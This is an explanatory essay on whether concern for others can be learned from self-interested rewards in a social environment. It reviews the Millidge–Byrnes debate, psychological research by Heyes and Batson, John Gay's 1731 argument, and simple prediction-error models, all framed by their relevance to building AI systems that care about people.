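# Can human empathy be learned from self-interest alone in a very social environment?

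## The question and the terms it needs

Empathy is the capacity to register what another person feels and, in most everyday uses of the word, to be moved by it. Suppose a three-year-old sees her friend fall over and start to cry. She stops playing, looks upset and brings the friend a toy. She isn't hurt and has lost nothing, so why do her friend's tears matter to her? Perhaps she was born with circuitry that makes another person's distress unpleasant. Or perhaps she was born caring only about her own food, comfort and safety, and three years among the people who provide them taught her to care how those people feel.

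The question took its present form in an exchange among writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (February 2023), Beren Millidge argued that caring about others results from the way mammalian brains learn which situations are rewarding. Steven Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (October 2024) that further learning would soon erase any such effect. A reader commented on the reply that a very social environment might be enough, because other people's wellbeing so often predicts one's own, but added that inborn rewards for things like smiles and touch would probably have to start the process. Byrnes was not persuaded, and has since proposed a brain circuit of his own, most recently in *Social drives 1* (2025).

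The question matters to alignment researchers. If selfish rewards and the right surroundings can produce concern for others, an AI system that learns from its own rewards might come to care about people in the same way. If concern instead needs a dedicated brain circuit, engineers would have to work out what that circuit computes and build something like it.

### What the word "empathy" covers

The crying-friend case combines several things that can occur separately. One is emotional contagion, or catching a feeling from someone else. The child can become distressed when she hears crying, even if she has no idea that her friend is sad. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) bases her definition of empathy on this kind of match, so I am empathising if your sadness makes me sad but not if it pleases me.

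Heyes argues that babies learn to link the sound of crying with the feeling of distress. Newborns reliably cry when they hear another newborn cry, and many researchers take this as a sign of inborn empathy. But newborns respond less to the cries of older infants, and there is some evidence that they respond most to recordings of themselves. We would expect this if babies learn the link from their own crying, which pairs the sound with the feeling from the first hours of life. One study found weaker responses to the baby's own cries, but Heyes attributes this to those cries being less novel, since the babies had produced them only 30 seconds before the test. Her case is good, but it concerns only contagion, and a child who catches her friend's distress may deal with it by leaving the room instead of helping.

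Empathetic simulation is Byrnes's term for representing what another person feels, with or without caring about it. His reply to Millidge gives the example of someone who is very good at imagining a victim's state of mind and uses the skill to capture and torture that victim. A chess player also imagines the opponent's intentions in order to thwart them. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of Byrnes's 2022 series on brain-like AI, gives the example of envy, where recognising that someone else is happy makes the observer unhappy. In the essay *My Empathy Is Rarely Kind*, the writer describes imagining being in other people's shoes and feeling disgust or disappointment, because that is what the writer would feel about themselves in that position.

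Prosocial concern is being moved to improve another person's wellbeing for its own sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, the social psychologist Daniel Batson (2009) calls the emotion behind it empathic concern. He holds that this emotion, felt for someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Concern does not require feeling what the other person feels. A bystander can be concerned for an unconscious accident victim even if the victim feels nothing.

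Helping is behaviour, which is a poor guide to motive. The child may have brought the toy to stop the noise, or because adults praise her when she shares. Concern can even reduce helping. Batson describes research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a short-term benefit but, for half the participants, also risked harming the recipient later. In that half, those whom the experimenters had led to feel empathic concern helped less than the others. Someone who only wanted to look kind, or to feel good about having helped, would have had no obvious reason to help less.

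Different authors use different names for these parts, and several of them use plain "empathy" for one part only.

| | Emotional contagion | Empathetic simulation | Prosocial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson | feeling as another feels | imagine-other perspective | empathic concern |
| Heyes | emotional contagion, or Empathy1 | mindreading, or cognitive empathy | compassion |
| Millidge | neural resonance | mentalizing | prosocial motivation |

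Millidge and Byrnes agree on how simulation arises. A brain that learns to predict the world will learn to represent other people's feelings, because people are a large and complicated part of the world and representing their feelings helps predict what they do. Millidge and Byrnes disagree on how concern arises, that is, why representing a friend's sadness should make anyone want to relieve it.

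### Rewards, values and prediction errors

All sides accept that wants ultimately depend on primary rewards, the reward or punishment signals that inborn brain circuits produce, such as those for pain or for eating when hungry. *Social drives 1* gives the example of cheese, which is not itself a reward, although a hungry mouse will probably get several reward signals while eating it. An inborn circuit that produces such a signal is called an innate drive. Byrnes places these circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, below the cortex.

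Everything else that seems good or bad has acquired a learned value from the rewards that followed it in the past. Write V for the learned value of a situation and r for the reward that follows it on some occasion. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The simplest learning rule moves the value a fraction of the way towards what happened:

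V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a toddler has an older sister who tends to share her snacks when she is cheerful. "My sister is cheerful" has a value of 0.2 for him, a snack gives a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. When she is cheerful and he gets a snack, the prediction error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. After many such occasions, her good mood will seem good to him, although he has no inborn circuit that responds to it.

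The rule can lower the value as well as raise it. If the sister stays cheerful but stops sharing, r is 0, every error is negative and the value falls back towards zero. Repeated updates also reduce the weight of older rewards. A reward from n occasions ago counts (1 − α)ⁿ times as much as the latest one, so if α is 0.1, a snack from ten occasions ago counts about a third as much as today's.

A separate V for every situation would be useless, because no situation recurs exactly. A brain needs a reward model, a learned mapping from a represented situation to the reward expected from it, which also covers situations the brain has never met. (Some authors call this a value function and reserve "reward model" for predictions of immediate reward, but the difference matters little in this dispute.) Millidge's argument centers on how such a mapping treats *my friend is crying* when it was learned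 from *I am crying*.

A toddler's liking for his sister can become concern even if he learned it through snacks, because a motive's origin doesn't determine its aim. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so comes to seem good as an end in itself. If the toddler now wants his sister to be cheerful, with no thought of food, then her cheerfulness is his goal and he satisfies Batson's definition. If a selfish origin ruled out concern, every learned motive would be disqualified in advance and there would be nothing to investigate. How long the want would last once the snacks stopped is a factual question, and Byrnes expects that it would not last long.

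### What counts as self-interested

A self-interested reward is a primary reward that depends only on the state of the learner's own body, so r = f(b), where b is that state. If a reward changes when another person's feelings change but the learner's body stays the same, it is not self-interested. The toddler's snack reward is self-interested because his sister's mood affects it only by changing what reaches his stomach.

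Rewards for affectionate touch are hard to classify. A hug acts on the recipient's own skin, so a reward for being hugged passes the test for self-interest, but it is also plainly a social drive, since it draws an infant towards other people. An inborn reward for seeing a smile is hard to classify for a different reason. It responds to a pattern on a face, so an actor's smile would trigger it as well as a happy person's. "Self-interest alone" therefore has a narrow reading, which covers food, warmth, pain and safety, and a looser one that also includes touch, smiles and company. Much of the disagreement is about whether the looser reading is needed to explain how empathy is learned.

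### Why empathy evolved, and how a child comes to have it

The exchange between Millidge and Byrnes is about how a particular brain comes to have empathy between birth and adulthood. This is easily confused with the question of why natural selection favoured empathy.

The usual evolutionary explanation, as Millidge summarises it, is reciprocity: animals that help and receive help in return leave more offspring than animals that others won't form coalitions with. Batson prefers to explain concern for strangers as an extension of parental care. He and his colleagues tested this idea by giving undergraduate women a newspaper article about a volunteer who helped "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for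 her on a seven-point scale: 4.25, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. So concern did not follow similarity to oneself. It did not follow babyishness very closely either, since the adult dog scored above the puppy. The women may simply have thought the student was better able to look after herself.

Even if Batson is right about parental care, it does not follow that a child's brain contains a circuit for concern. Selection could have produced such a circuit, or it could have produced a long, dependent childhood and a good general learner that acquires concern through experience.

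Even if a trait would give an evolutionary advantage, evolution may not be able to build a brain that has it. In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares the genome to a programmer who can edit the code that trains an image classifier but can't control the training pictures. The programmer can't make the finished classifier confused about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres in particular, because nothing in the code represents Camry tyres. Byrnes thinks the brain often poses the same difficulty, because a child acquires her concepts of her friend, and of her friend being sad, only through experience. Anyone who says that evolution gave people concern for others therefore needs to explain how inborn circuitry could pick out the right thoughts to reward.

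### Three accounts

Answers to the lifetime question fall into three groups, according to what they allow to be inborn. The labels for these groups are not the participants' own. All three groups accept an inborn capacity to learn and primary rewards for things like food and pain.

The strict learned account claims that prosocial concern needs no innate social drive. On this account, the friend's tears matter to the child because other people's tears have come with bad things for her, such as a game ending or a parent being too upset to make dinner, or because they resemble her own tears closely enough to feel somewhat bad too.

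On the minimal-drive account, the child is also born with simple social rewards, such as liking touch, smiles and company. These make other people worth attending to before she understands anything about their inner lives, but she still has to learn concern for their feelings. The tears matter at first because a crying friend has stopped smiling and playing with her, and over time the friend's sadness itself comes to seem bad.

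The innate-concern account adds an evolved circuit that makes another's perceived feelings rewarding or punishing in themselves. The child must still learn who her friends are and what sadness looks like. But when she believes her friend is sad, the circuit produces an unpleasant signal that doesn't depend on any earlier benefit to her.

An inborn reward for smiles and a circuit for concern would respond differently when a child's friend is miserable but hides it behind a smile. The reward would respond to the smile, while the circuit would respond to the misery, provided the child knew about it.

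Byrnes holds the innate-concern account and thinks people also have other social drives, such as those for company and for caring for children. The reader who brought up the social environment first considered the strict account, then settled on something close to the minimal-drive account. Millidge's post comes closest to the strict account on where concern comes from, although he allows that evolution has since strengthened concern in some settings, such as parenting, and suppressed it towards rivals.

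## Concern for others as a spillover from one's own rewards

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that a purely selfish learner can come to value other people's experiences by mistake. The learner learns which of its own situations are good or bad, then judges other people's situations the same way because they look similar.

### How value spreads from me to her

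In Millidge's account, much of the cortex starts out more or less random and learns by predicting its own sensory input. This produces a world model, an internal description detailed enough to represent kitchens, quarrels and a friend's tears. The reward signals are crude by comparison, perhaps only a few numbers at a time. A child's reward model therefore has to generalize from the situations she has lived through to all others, including imagined ones, because planning means imagining an action and judging the result.

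How far a learned value extends depends on how the world model represents situations. Each situation is represented by a pattern of activity across many neurons, and situations with a lot in common have similar patterns. A reward model that varies smoothly gives similar patterns similar values. A good world model will include a general concept of pain, since falls hurt and lead to crying whoever falls. "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" therefore share much of their pattern. The child has learned that the first is bad, so her reward model makes the second somewhat bad too, although her friend's pain has never hurt her. Millidge calls this proto-empathy. Since the brain plans by looking for imagined situations with high predicted value, she now has the same kind of motive to end her friend's pain as she has to end her own.

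Millidge thinks the same mistake happens in two separate systems. One is the reward model, which shapes plans and which he places in the midbrain and basal ganglia. The other centres on the amygdala and learns to predict when the body is about to need a reflex such as flinching. When this second system overgeneralises, the child winces at her friend's fall. On his account, then, prosocial concern and emotional contagion arise in similar ways but from different brain systems.

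A brain could avoid this spillover by keeping a wholly egocentric world model, with one concept for its own pain and an unrelated one for anyone else's. Millidge replies that this would be wasteful, because every concept would need two copies, which would take at least twice the storage and data. A child who had burned her hand on a stove would have to learn separately that stoves burn other people. This is a good argument against complete separation, but a brain can also keep one shared concept of pain and add a marker for whose pain it is, which takes little extra storage or data.

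Millidge predicts from this argument that empathy should come in degrees and that people should feel more of it for those who resemble them. He cites large studies in which people empathise more with their own group and with species whose ancestors split from ours more recently. But kinship or reciprocity would also explain favouritism towards one's own group. And in Batson's experiment with the injured "Kayla", the women reported the least concern for the character they rated as most like themselves.

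His prediction that essentially all mammals have some empathy is more distinctive, because it ties empathy to the brain's design rather than to social living. It implies that even a solitary, territorial mammal should have some. The animals he lists (rats and mice, elephants, dolphins, monkeys, apes, and crows and their relatives) mostly live in groups, so evidence of empathy in them fits both his explanation and the alternative that social species evolved a special circuit for it.

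### The perception-action model and mirror neurons

In *Empathy*, Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal (2002) proposed the perception-action model, in which seeing a feeling and having it use the same representations. Attending to another individual's state activates the observer's own representations of that state, which set off bodily responses unless something inhibits them. For example, a filmgoer winces when the hero gets hurt. A later paper, *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations*, describes the shared representations as a by-product of the nervous system efficiently using what it had already encoded.

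Millidge says in a footnote that his theory is very similar to the perception-action model, and that his contribution is to argue that nothing special had to evolve. The two are closer than that suggests, because Preston and de Waal also trace empathy to a general design of the nervous system that is useful for reasons more basic than helping. They also mention the saving in storage. Millidge adds an account of how shared representation could lead to value. The perception-action model explains why the filmgoer winces, and his reward model is meant to explain why she would make an effort to stop the injury if it were real.

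Preston and de Waal also note that automatic matching weakens with age. They attribute this partly to growing control by the prefrontal cortex and partly to the brain's representations of self and other becoming more separate. The second cause is the kind of learning Byrnes bases his objection on.

Mirror neurons, the best-known example of a shared representation, are cells in a monkey's motor areas that fire both when the monkey picks up a raisin and when it watches someone else do so. Millidge finds them unsurprising, since a good world model should represent grasping the same way no matter who is doing it, just as it should recognise a cup wherever it appears in view.

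Heyes (2010), in *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, gives a more detailed account of how mirror neurons could arise without evolving for the purpose. Some neurons respond to the sight of an action and others help to produce one. Before learning, the connections between the two groups are weak and unsystematic. When a monkey watches its own hand grasp something, the neurons for seeing a grasp and for making one are active together, and the connection between them grows stronger. Eventually the sight of a grasp activates the neurons for making one, even if the hand belongs to someone else. For this learning to happen, seeing the action must predict performing it, as well as occur close to it in time. An infant can't watch her own lips, so for lip movements she needs a mirror or an adult who copies her. Heyes concludes that mirror neurons are partly a product of social interaction.

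Her hypothesis supports Millidge in one respect, since ordinary learning would be enough to link one's own actions with other people's. But experience can also change the links it has built. Heyes points to evidence that training can change the human mirror system even in adulthood. The system normally responds more to the sight of moving hands than moving feet, but training people to move their hands while watching feet, and their feet while watching hands, can reverse this pattern.

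Mirror neurons also don't amount to concern for others. The ones Heyes discusses match movements, and a cell that fires both when you grasp something and when I do doesn't make either grasp good or bad. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons could come from associative learning and still help people infer one another's goals. If so, they would contribute to empathetic simulation.

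### Two features: eating, and being the eater

We can work through the dispute with a model that has only two features. Let x₁ be 1 when eating is happening, and let x₂ be 1 when I am the eater. Otherwise each is 0. The learned value of a scene is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. After each scene, the weight of every feature that was present changes by α(r − V), the learning rate times the prediction error.

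Suppose a child has only ever paid attention to her own meals. Each time, both features are present (eating is happening, and she is the eater) and the reward is 1, so the two weights rise together. If α is 0.1, each weight is 0.1 after one meal and 0.18 after two. They stop rising at 0.5 each, when they add up to 1. If she then notices her brother eating, only the first feature is present, so the value of the scene is 0.5. His meal seems half as good to her as her own, although his meals have never rewarded her.

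The answer is one half because half the features are shared. With four shared features (such as eating, a plate, a spoon and a smile) and one for being the eater, each weight would end at 0.2 and her brother's meal would be worth 0.8. If only one feature in ten were shared, the meal would be worth 0.1. Her brother's meal is worth more when it shares more features with her own, as Millidge's prediction about similarity implies.

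Now suppose her meals alternate with her brother's, and she sees that his bring her no reward. At his first meal the prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so w₁ drops to 0.45. The weight w₂ doesn't change, because she wasn't the eater. At her own next meal she expects 0.95 and gets 1, so both weights go up by 0.005. Over many repetitions his meals lower w₁, and w₂ rises at her own meals to make up most of the difference.

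| | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (I am the eater) | Value of her meal | Value of his meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own meals only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After 10 alternations | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| After 50 alternations | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If each of them eats three meals a day, fifty alternations take less than three weeks. The three-week figure means little because the choice of α is arbitrary, but a different small α would lead to the same end point. The arithmetic for pain is the same with the signs reversed, so the value of her friend's pain starts at −0.5 and rises to 0.

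Helping weakens the spillover. Suppose her friend's tears have a value of −0.5 for her, she fetches a toy, and the tears stop. Nothing bad has happened to her, so the error is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, a positive error makes the preceding action more likely, so she would learn to fetch toys. But the same error moves the value of the tears from −0.5 to −0.45, so each time she comforts her friend, she has slightly less reason to do it again.

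### Tofu and feta

Byrnes first made this objection in the comments under Millidge's post, with chocolate as his example. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes a person's brain expect a reward, and the person then tastes nothing, the prediction error should correct the reward model. But he added that adults do have empathy, and "that needs to be explained".

*Against empathy-by-default* uses tofu and feta to argue that one's own rewards don't spill over into concern for others by default. The two foods look similar and can both be picked up with a fork, but an adult's opinion of one doesn't affect her opinion of the other. Her world model has to distinguish them because they differ in taste and nutrition, and this lets her reward model value them separately. Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with his friend Ahmed eating it. These differ even more, because Byrnes tastes the tofu,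 fills up and ought to chew only when he is the one eating. No sane adult confuses the two situations, and he thinks the same is true of his own happiness and Ahmed's.

The comparison shows that brains can learn separate values for similar things, which is all Byrnes strictly needs to show, but it is less convincing about how quickly they learn them. A bite of feta has a strong taste, whereas watching Ahmed eat produces no taste, and in the two-feature example, learning from such absences took dozens of occasions. Byrnes's remark that the spillover wouldn't last five minutes is probably an exaggeration, but an adult has watched other people eat thousands of times.

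Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, just as a child who loves tofu will probably like the look of feta until she tastes it or someone tells her it isn't tofu. He also accepts that an overlap in meaning lasts. Some of the same neurons probably fire when he thinks of himself eating tofu and when he thinks of Ahmed eating it, and likewise for happiness. In the two-feature example, x₁ is still 1 at the brother's meals after w₁ has fallen to zero. The child still recognises that he is eating, but this no longer makes the scene any better for her. Byrnes thinks evolved social instincts may use this overlap.

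The reader who suggested that a very social environment might be enough accepted that further learning will separate one's own case from other people's. In that comment thread, the reader therefore revised Millidge's thesis to say that only "the potential for empathy" arises by default.

### What could stop the unlearning

One possibility Byrnes raised under Millidge's post is that the reward model gets no information about whose experience it is evaluating. In the example, this means deleting x₂. The model could not then tell the child's meals from her brother's, and with equal numbers of each, both would settle at a value of 0.5. The spillover would be permanent, but when hungry, the child would want her own dinner no more than she wanted her brother to have his. Byrnes thought it would be hard to keep this information from the model, and doing so would also make the child bad at feeding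 herself.

He also mentioned regularisation, which means penalising a model for complexity, but didn't say how it would help. As a simple example, suppose the learner minimises its squared errors on one meal of each kind plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. It settles at about 0.08 for w₁ and 0.84 for w₂, because spreading value over both features keeps the weights small. Her brother's meal therefore keeps a small positive value indefinitely. A small leftover like this is quite possible in a real brain, but it would be a weak motive next to her own dinner, and people sometimes give up a great deal for each other.

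Jan Kulveit's comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, under Byrnes's post, suggests another way empathy could arise. Each of us already has a brain that is very good at behaving like a person, so the easiest way to guess what someone else will do is to run their situation through it, and this sets off some of the same feelings. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, another forum essay, compares this to a program that writes its model of other people's emotions to the memory address from which it reads its own.

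This unpleasant feeling is harder to unlearn than a mistaken forecast. If it comes from doing the simulation, it returns each time someone simulates a person in pain, and it lasts as long as simulation remains the best way to predict people. But the feeling doesn't determine how people act. Byrnes replies that a sociopath might see Ahmed get punched, briefly think of being punched himself, remember that this punch doesn't hurt him, and carry on whistling. Another commenter points out that people can stop thinking about how someone feels, and they lose little by doing so if that person has no power over them.

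Flinching may last for a different reason. Byrnes admits that he still cringes a bit when he sees someone unexpectedly punched in the stomach. In a comment under *Against empathy-by-default*, he explains why his brain might not correct this. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2 per cent chance of preceding a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time, because about fifty needless tensings do less harm than one serious injury. A learning system for reflexes should therefore respond only weakly to false alarms. With a learning rate of 0.1, a habit loses half its strength after about seven false alarms. At 0.001, it takes about 690, or more than fifty years for someone who sees one punch a month.

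I find this persuasive for flinching, but it doesn't carry over to concern.

Needless concern can lead a person to waste time, food and money. Byrnes also guesses that the brain devotes some 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe, so it should be far better at telling the two cases apart when judging thoughts. A commenter under Millidge's post similarly argues that a harmless flinch could easily survive evolution, but that learning ought to remove a habit of changing one's plans to avoid flinching. In Millidge's terms, the spillover may persist in the reflex system but disappear from the reward model.

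Millidge accepts much of the objection. He replied to Byrnes that people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience, and that repeated exposure dulls their reactions to other people's pleasures as well as their pains. Byrnes had suggested that people learn to direct their attention away from distressing sights. Millidge thought this couldn't be the main cause, because people would then seek out pleasant ones. He also agreed with another commenter that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and described it as a natural starting point for caring that further training could strengthen.

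To explain why empathy sometimes lasts, Byrnes also proposed that the prediction error from the spillover could go to another brain region, which would check whether it concerned a friend or an enemy and then deliver real reward or punishment. A friend's happiness would bring a reward, so the reward model's prediction would be correct and there would be nothing to unlearn. An enemy's misfortune could bring a reward too. Spillover alone can't explain that, because it gives another person's pain the same sign as one's own. In Byrnes's example, a woman called Alice has stolen his kettle, and he would be pleased if she burned her fingers on it, even if she was alone and he never saw her again.

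Millidge cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents that fits this picture. Both groups showed an early empathic response to both sides, then suppressed it for the other side. He infers that they had learned the suppression, since evolution couldn't have encoded in advance who the enemy would be. The early response to both sides had survived well into adolescence, but the study doesn't show whether it began as spillover or came from an inborn circuit.

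The proposed mechanism would work, but it is incompatible with the strict learned account. A circuit that produces real reward when a friend is happy is an innate social drive, even if the child has to learn who her friends are. Byrnes asked how the region would tell a friend from an enemy, and Millidge's proposal leaves that open. Without such a circuit, spillover can explain a young child's first impulse to care and perhaps an adult's wince. It cannot explain concern that lasts for decades if other people's meals bring the learner nothing, though that condition often fails for a small child who eats when her family eats.

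## The case that a very social environment is enough

A child's liking for her brother's meals fades if those meals bring her nothing. A reader commenting on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that in some environments they would benefit her a good deal. The reader imagined a very social species whose young can rarely look after themselves. For such an animal, others' wellbeing often predicts its own, and giving someone something, even just a smile, makes the animal more likely to be fed. If a child in that environment learned to like seeing her mother happy, her reward model would have picked up a real regularity, and further experience would confirm it.

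This is probably the best hope for the strict learned account, because it works even if the child knows whose happiness it is, and so doesn't rely on the confusion between self and other that Byrnes attacks. The reader was tentative, though, and thought inborn tendencies, such as those for grooming or infant care, would more plausibly get the learning started.

Gunnar Zarncke, who writes about brain-like AI, describes similar learning between two adults. Alice is an atheist and Rick goes to church. Alice has learned that good things happen to her when she makes Rick happy, so thoughts of a happy Rick now appeal to her. She thinks of being close to him in church, or of how glad he would be if she came along, and enough of these thoughts appeal to her that she goes. Going turns out well, which makes church more attractive, and eventually she converts. Self-interest has shaped what she wants,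 though she never planned to please Rick by converting or calculated what she would gain. But some of the thoughts Zarncke lists are about Alice being happy because Rick is happy, and these aren't yet concern for Rick, because they still attract her through her own happiness.

### What a brother's meal is worth

In the two-feature example, w₁ is the weight on someone eating, and w₂ is the weight on the child being the one who eats. If the child gains nothing when her brother eats, w₁ falls to 0.

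Now suppose her brother shares. When he eats, she gets some of his food 60 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.5 to her, and nothing the rest of the time. Her average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the value of his meal settles around that figure, with w₁ at 0.3 and w₂ at 0.7.

The prediction errors continue after the value reaches 0.3. If he shares, the error is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, and if he doesn't, it is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises by 0.02 or falls by 0.03. He shares three times for every two times he doesn't, so the changes cancel out. In the spillover case, every error at his meals was negative, so the value could only fall.

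The child's value for her brother's meal approaches 0.3 wherever it starts. If spillover has set it at 0.5, alternating meals lower it on average to 0.40 after ten rounds and 0.32 after fifty. If she has kept the two cases apart from the beginning, it starts at 0 and rises to 0.3. Millidge's mechanism may give her a head start, but the reader's proposal would work without it.

A value of 0.3 also limits what she will do for him. If she can get her brother fed by giving up a quarter of her own meal, she should, since she loses 0.25 and gains 0.3. If it takes half her meal, she should refuse. Her concern for him can never exceed the average benefit she learned it from. This limit is serious because, as Byrnes points out in the same thread, people submit to torture and upend their lives out of empathy.

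### Envy

The same rule can make another person's good fortune unpleasant. When food is short, the child may go hungry because her brother has eaten, and hunger is a punishment that depends only on her own body. Suppose this hunger is a punishment of 0.5. The value of his meal to her then depends on how often each outcome follows.

| After her brother eats | Value of his meal |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens to her | 0 |
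| He shares 60% of the time; otherwise nothing happens | 0.3 |
| He shares 60% of the time; otherwise she goes hungry | 0.1 |
| He shares 20% of the time; otherwise she goes hungry | −0.3 |

In the last row w₁ is −0.3 and w₂ rises to 1.3, so her own dinner is still worth 1, but she now dislikes seeing him eat. If he got a cake at school that she could never have had, seeing him eat it would still bother her. This reaction looks like envy, and spillover alone can't produce it.

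She can also learn to tell the cases apart. If he shares when the pot is full but not when it is nearly empty, she will learn to enjoy watching him eat from a full pot and to resent him taking the last piece.

The reader's proposal also suggests an answer to Byrnes's question, in the comments under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, of how a brain region could tell a friend from an enemy. It doesn't require a separate brain region for this. A friend is someone whose good days have tended to be good for the child, and an enemy is someone whose good days have left her worse off.

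This works better for old rivals than for new ones. Byrnes was ready to enjoy Alice's burned fingers because she had once stolen his kettle. If the theft was worth −1 to him and his learning rate is 0.1, it would lower the value he places on Alice's happiness only from 0 to −0.1. He could have a higher learning rate for serious offences, or reason that a thief will steal again. But he said he would be pleased even if he never saw Alice again, and in that case her burned fingers would not benefit him.

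### From the family to strangers

The reader's argument extends beyond families. The reader says that being nice to people brings good results in almost every environment, so people correctly predict that it will continue to. For example, a religious person who moves to the city will soon find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but being nice still does. The reader also claims that people who have lived in more varied communities tend to develop a more general morality.

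The learning rule gives some support to that last claim. Leave the child's own meals aside, and give her reward model one feature for the fact that someone else is doing well and another for each particular person. Suppose each person she knows brings her an average benefit of 0.3 when doing well. If she knows only her brother, the two weights rise together and stop at 0.15 each, so a stranger's wellbeing is worth 0.15 to her. If she knows several people, the general weight grows with every one of them, while each personal weight grows only with its owner. With n people, the general weight ends at

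0.3 × n / (n + 1)

That comes to 0.2 for two people, 0.25 for five and 0.27 for nine. So a child who has dealt with nine helpful people should care nearly as much about a tenth person as about those nine.

But this is only her starting attitude to the tenth person. If she learns that his wellbeing does nothing for her, the value she places on it falls, as it would after any other mistaken forecast. She also gets a negative error when she hears about a famine on another continent and her own day goes on as before. The reader's proposal can therefore support goodwill towards people she might deal with, but it gives her little lasting reason to care about people she will never meet.

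Matthew Barnett, whom Byrnes had mentioned as holding a related view, says in the same thread that people behave roughly this way. He thinks most people genuinely care about victims of distant genocides, but few would pay much to help them. He calls people "largely selfish", meaning that they care mostly about themselves, their families, their friends and their tribe, in roughly that order. Three of those four are other people, so this is broader than self-interest in the narrow sense. But his ranking resembles what the arithmetic gives, if family members' fortunes affect a person's own more than strangers' do.

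### Wanting to be nice and wanting others to be well

The reader gives two reasons why concern for others might benefit the person who feels it. One is that other people's wellbeing predicts one's own. The other is that being nice to people makes them nice in return. A self-interested person would learn different things from each.

Suppose a girl's elderly neighbour has ice on her front steps. If the girl has learned to value the neighbour's wellbeing, she will be glad that someone has cleared the ice, whoever did it, and she may clear it herself before anyone is awake. If she has learned to value being nice, she will want to be the one who clears it. And if she has been rewarded for being nice only when people noticed, she will prefer to clear it while the neighbour is at the window.

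Batson's definition of concern requires the other person's welfare to be the goal. The girl could develop that goal by learning that she benefits when other people are doing well. If she learns only that she benefits from being nice, she could come to enjoy doing good deeds but care little about whether they help.

Most of the reader's evidence for generality is about niceness rather than concern for others. A polite and helpful person plausibly gets on well in nearly any town, but it is much less plausible that she benefits whenever someone there has a good day. Most people's moods and fortunes make no difference to her, and they thank her or do her a favour later because they know what she did. So the proposal explains concern for others less well the more widely it is applied.

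Byrnes made a related complaint when the reader suggested that social instincts and indirect self-interest may both contribute to empathy. Byrnes replied that people usually call kindness that ultimately leads to tastier food and less pain flattery or sucking up, and that they distrust it because the flatterer will turn on them when the situation changes. Whether learned kindness would disappear so quickly depends on what people do when the benefits stop.

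Barnett's own theory is about rules more than feelings. In a society where theft is illegal and people need jobs to earn money, people usually benefit from being useful to others. He argues that most people learn that hurting others doesn't serve their own interests, adopt a general presumption against it, and come to hold this as a moral principle. He expects these principles to change with the incentives, so he thinks that if slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, most people would end up believing that hurting animals is wrong.

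Byrnes replies that useful rules don't generally become moral ones. It is usually a good idea to wear shoes that fit or to use a bookmark, but nobody condemns a person for losing her place in a book. If a book is too fragile for a bookmark, people don't use one. Barnett accepts that people moralise only some useful behaviours, and suggests that they learn from others which ones to moralise. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why a child should care so much about what others teach her to condemn. Byrnes thinks the child has an inborn drive to win the approval of people she admires.

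Even if Barnett is right about moral principles, having them is not the same as having concern for others. Someone may refuse to steal from her neighbour because she thinks stealing is wrong, without caring how the neighbour feels.

### John Gay's argument of 1731

The idea that people learn benevolence from their own happiness is nearly three centuries old. In 1731 John Gay, an English clergyman, published an essay on virtue as the preface to a translation of a Latin treatise on the problem of evil. *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* describes him as the first modern philosopher to claim that moral action aims at universal happiness. *Gay, John (1699–1745)* traces his influence on Abraham Tucker and William Paley, who later gave utilitarianism a religious basis.

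Gay needed to explain why anyone would want to be virtuous if virtue means promoting everyone's happiness. He argued that people come to associate the idea of their own happiness with the idea of other people's, and that this gives them benevolent motives. He added that people come to approve of benevolence because they recognise that their own happiness depends on the general happiness.

Either of these claims could be true of a person without the other. A toddler may enjoy her mother's smile long before she can think about the general happiness. A calculating adult may see that she does better in a happy town and vote accordingly, without being moved by anyone's joy. Gay's first claim is close to the reader's proposal about wellbeing, while his second resembles Barnett's view that moral principles reflect what is useful.

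Something useful can become an end in itself. A miser, for example, first wants money for what it will buy, then comes to love the money and can hardly bear to spend it. A child's liking for her mother's happiness might change in the same way. But the miser's money can still buy things, so the example doesn't show what would happen if it became worthless.

Benevolence would last longer if it were learned by simple association than if it were learned from prediction errors. If two ideas become linked whenever they occur together, and nothing ever weakens the link, a few happy years with her mother would fix the child's affection for life. Under the prediction-error rule used here, the child also learns from the times when her mother is happy and nothing good happens to her, and these lower the value she places on her mother's happiness. A modern defender of Gay would have to say how often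 such times occur.

The opposing tradition holds that even love is self-serving. Batson quotes La Rochefoucauld, the French writer of maxims: "The most disinterested love is, after all, but a kind of bargain". Batson calls this the orthodox Western answer and argues against it. Someone who follows Gay's argument can accept part of both views, because an affection that began as a bargain need not remain one.

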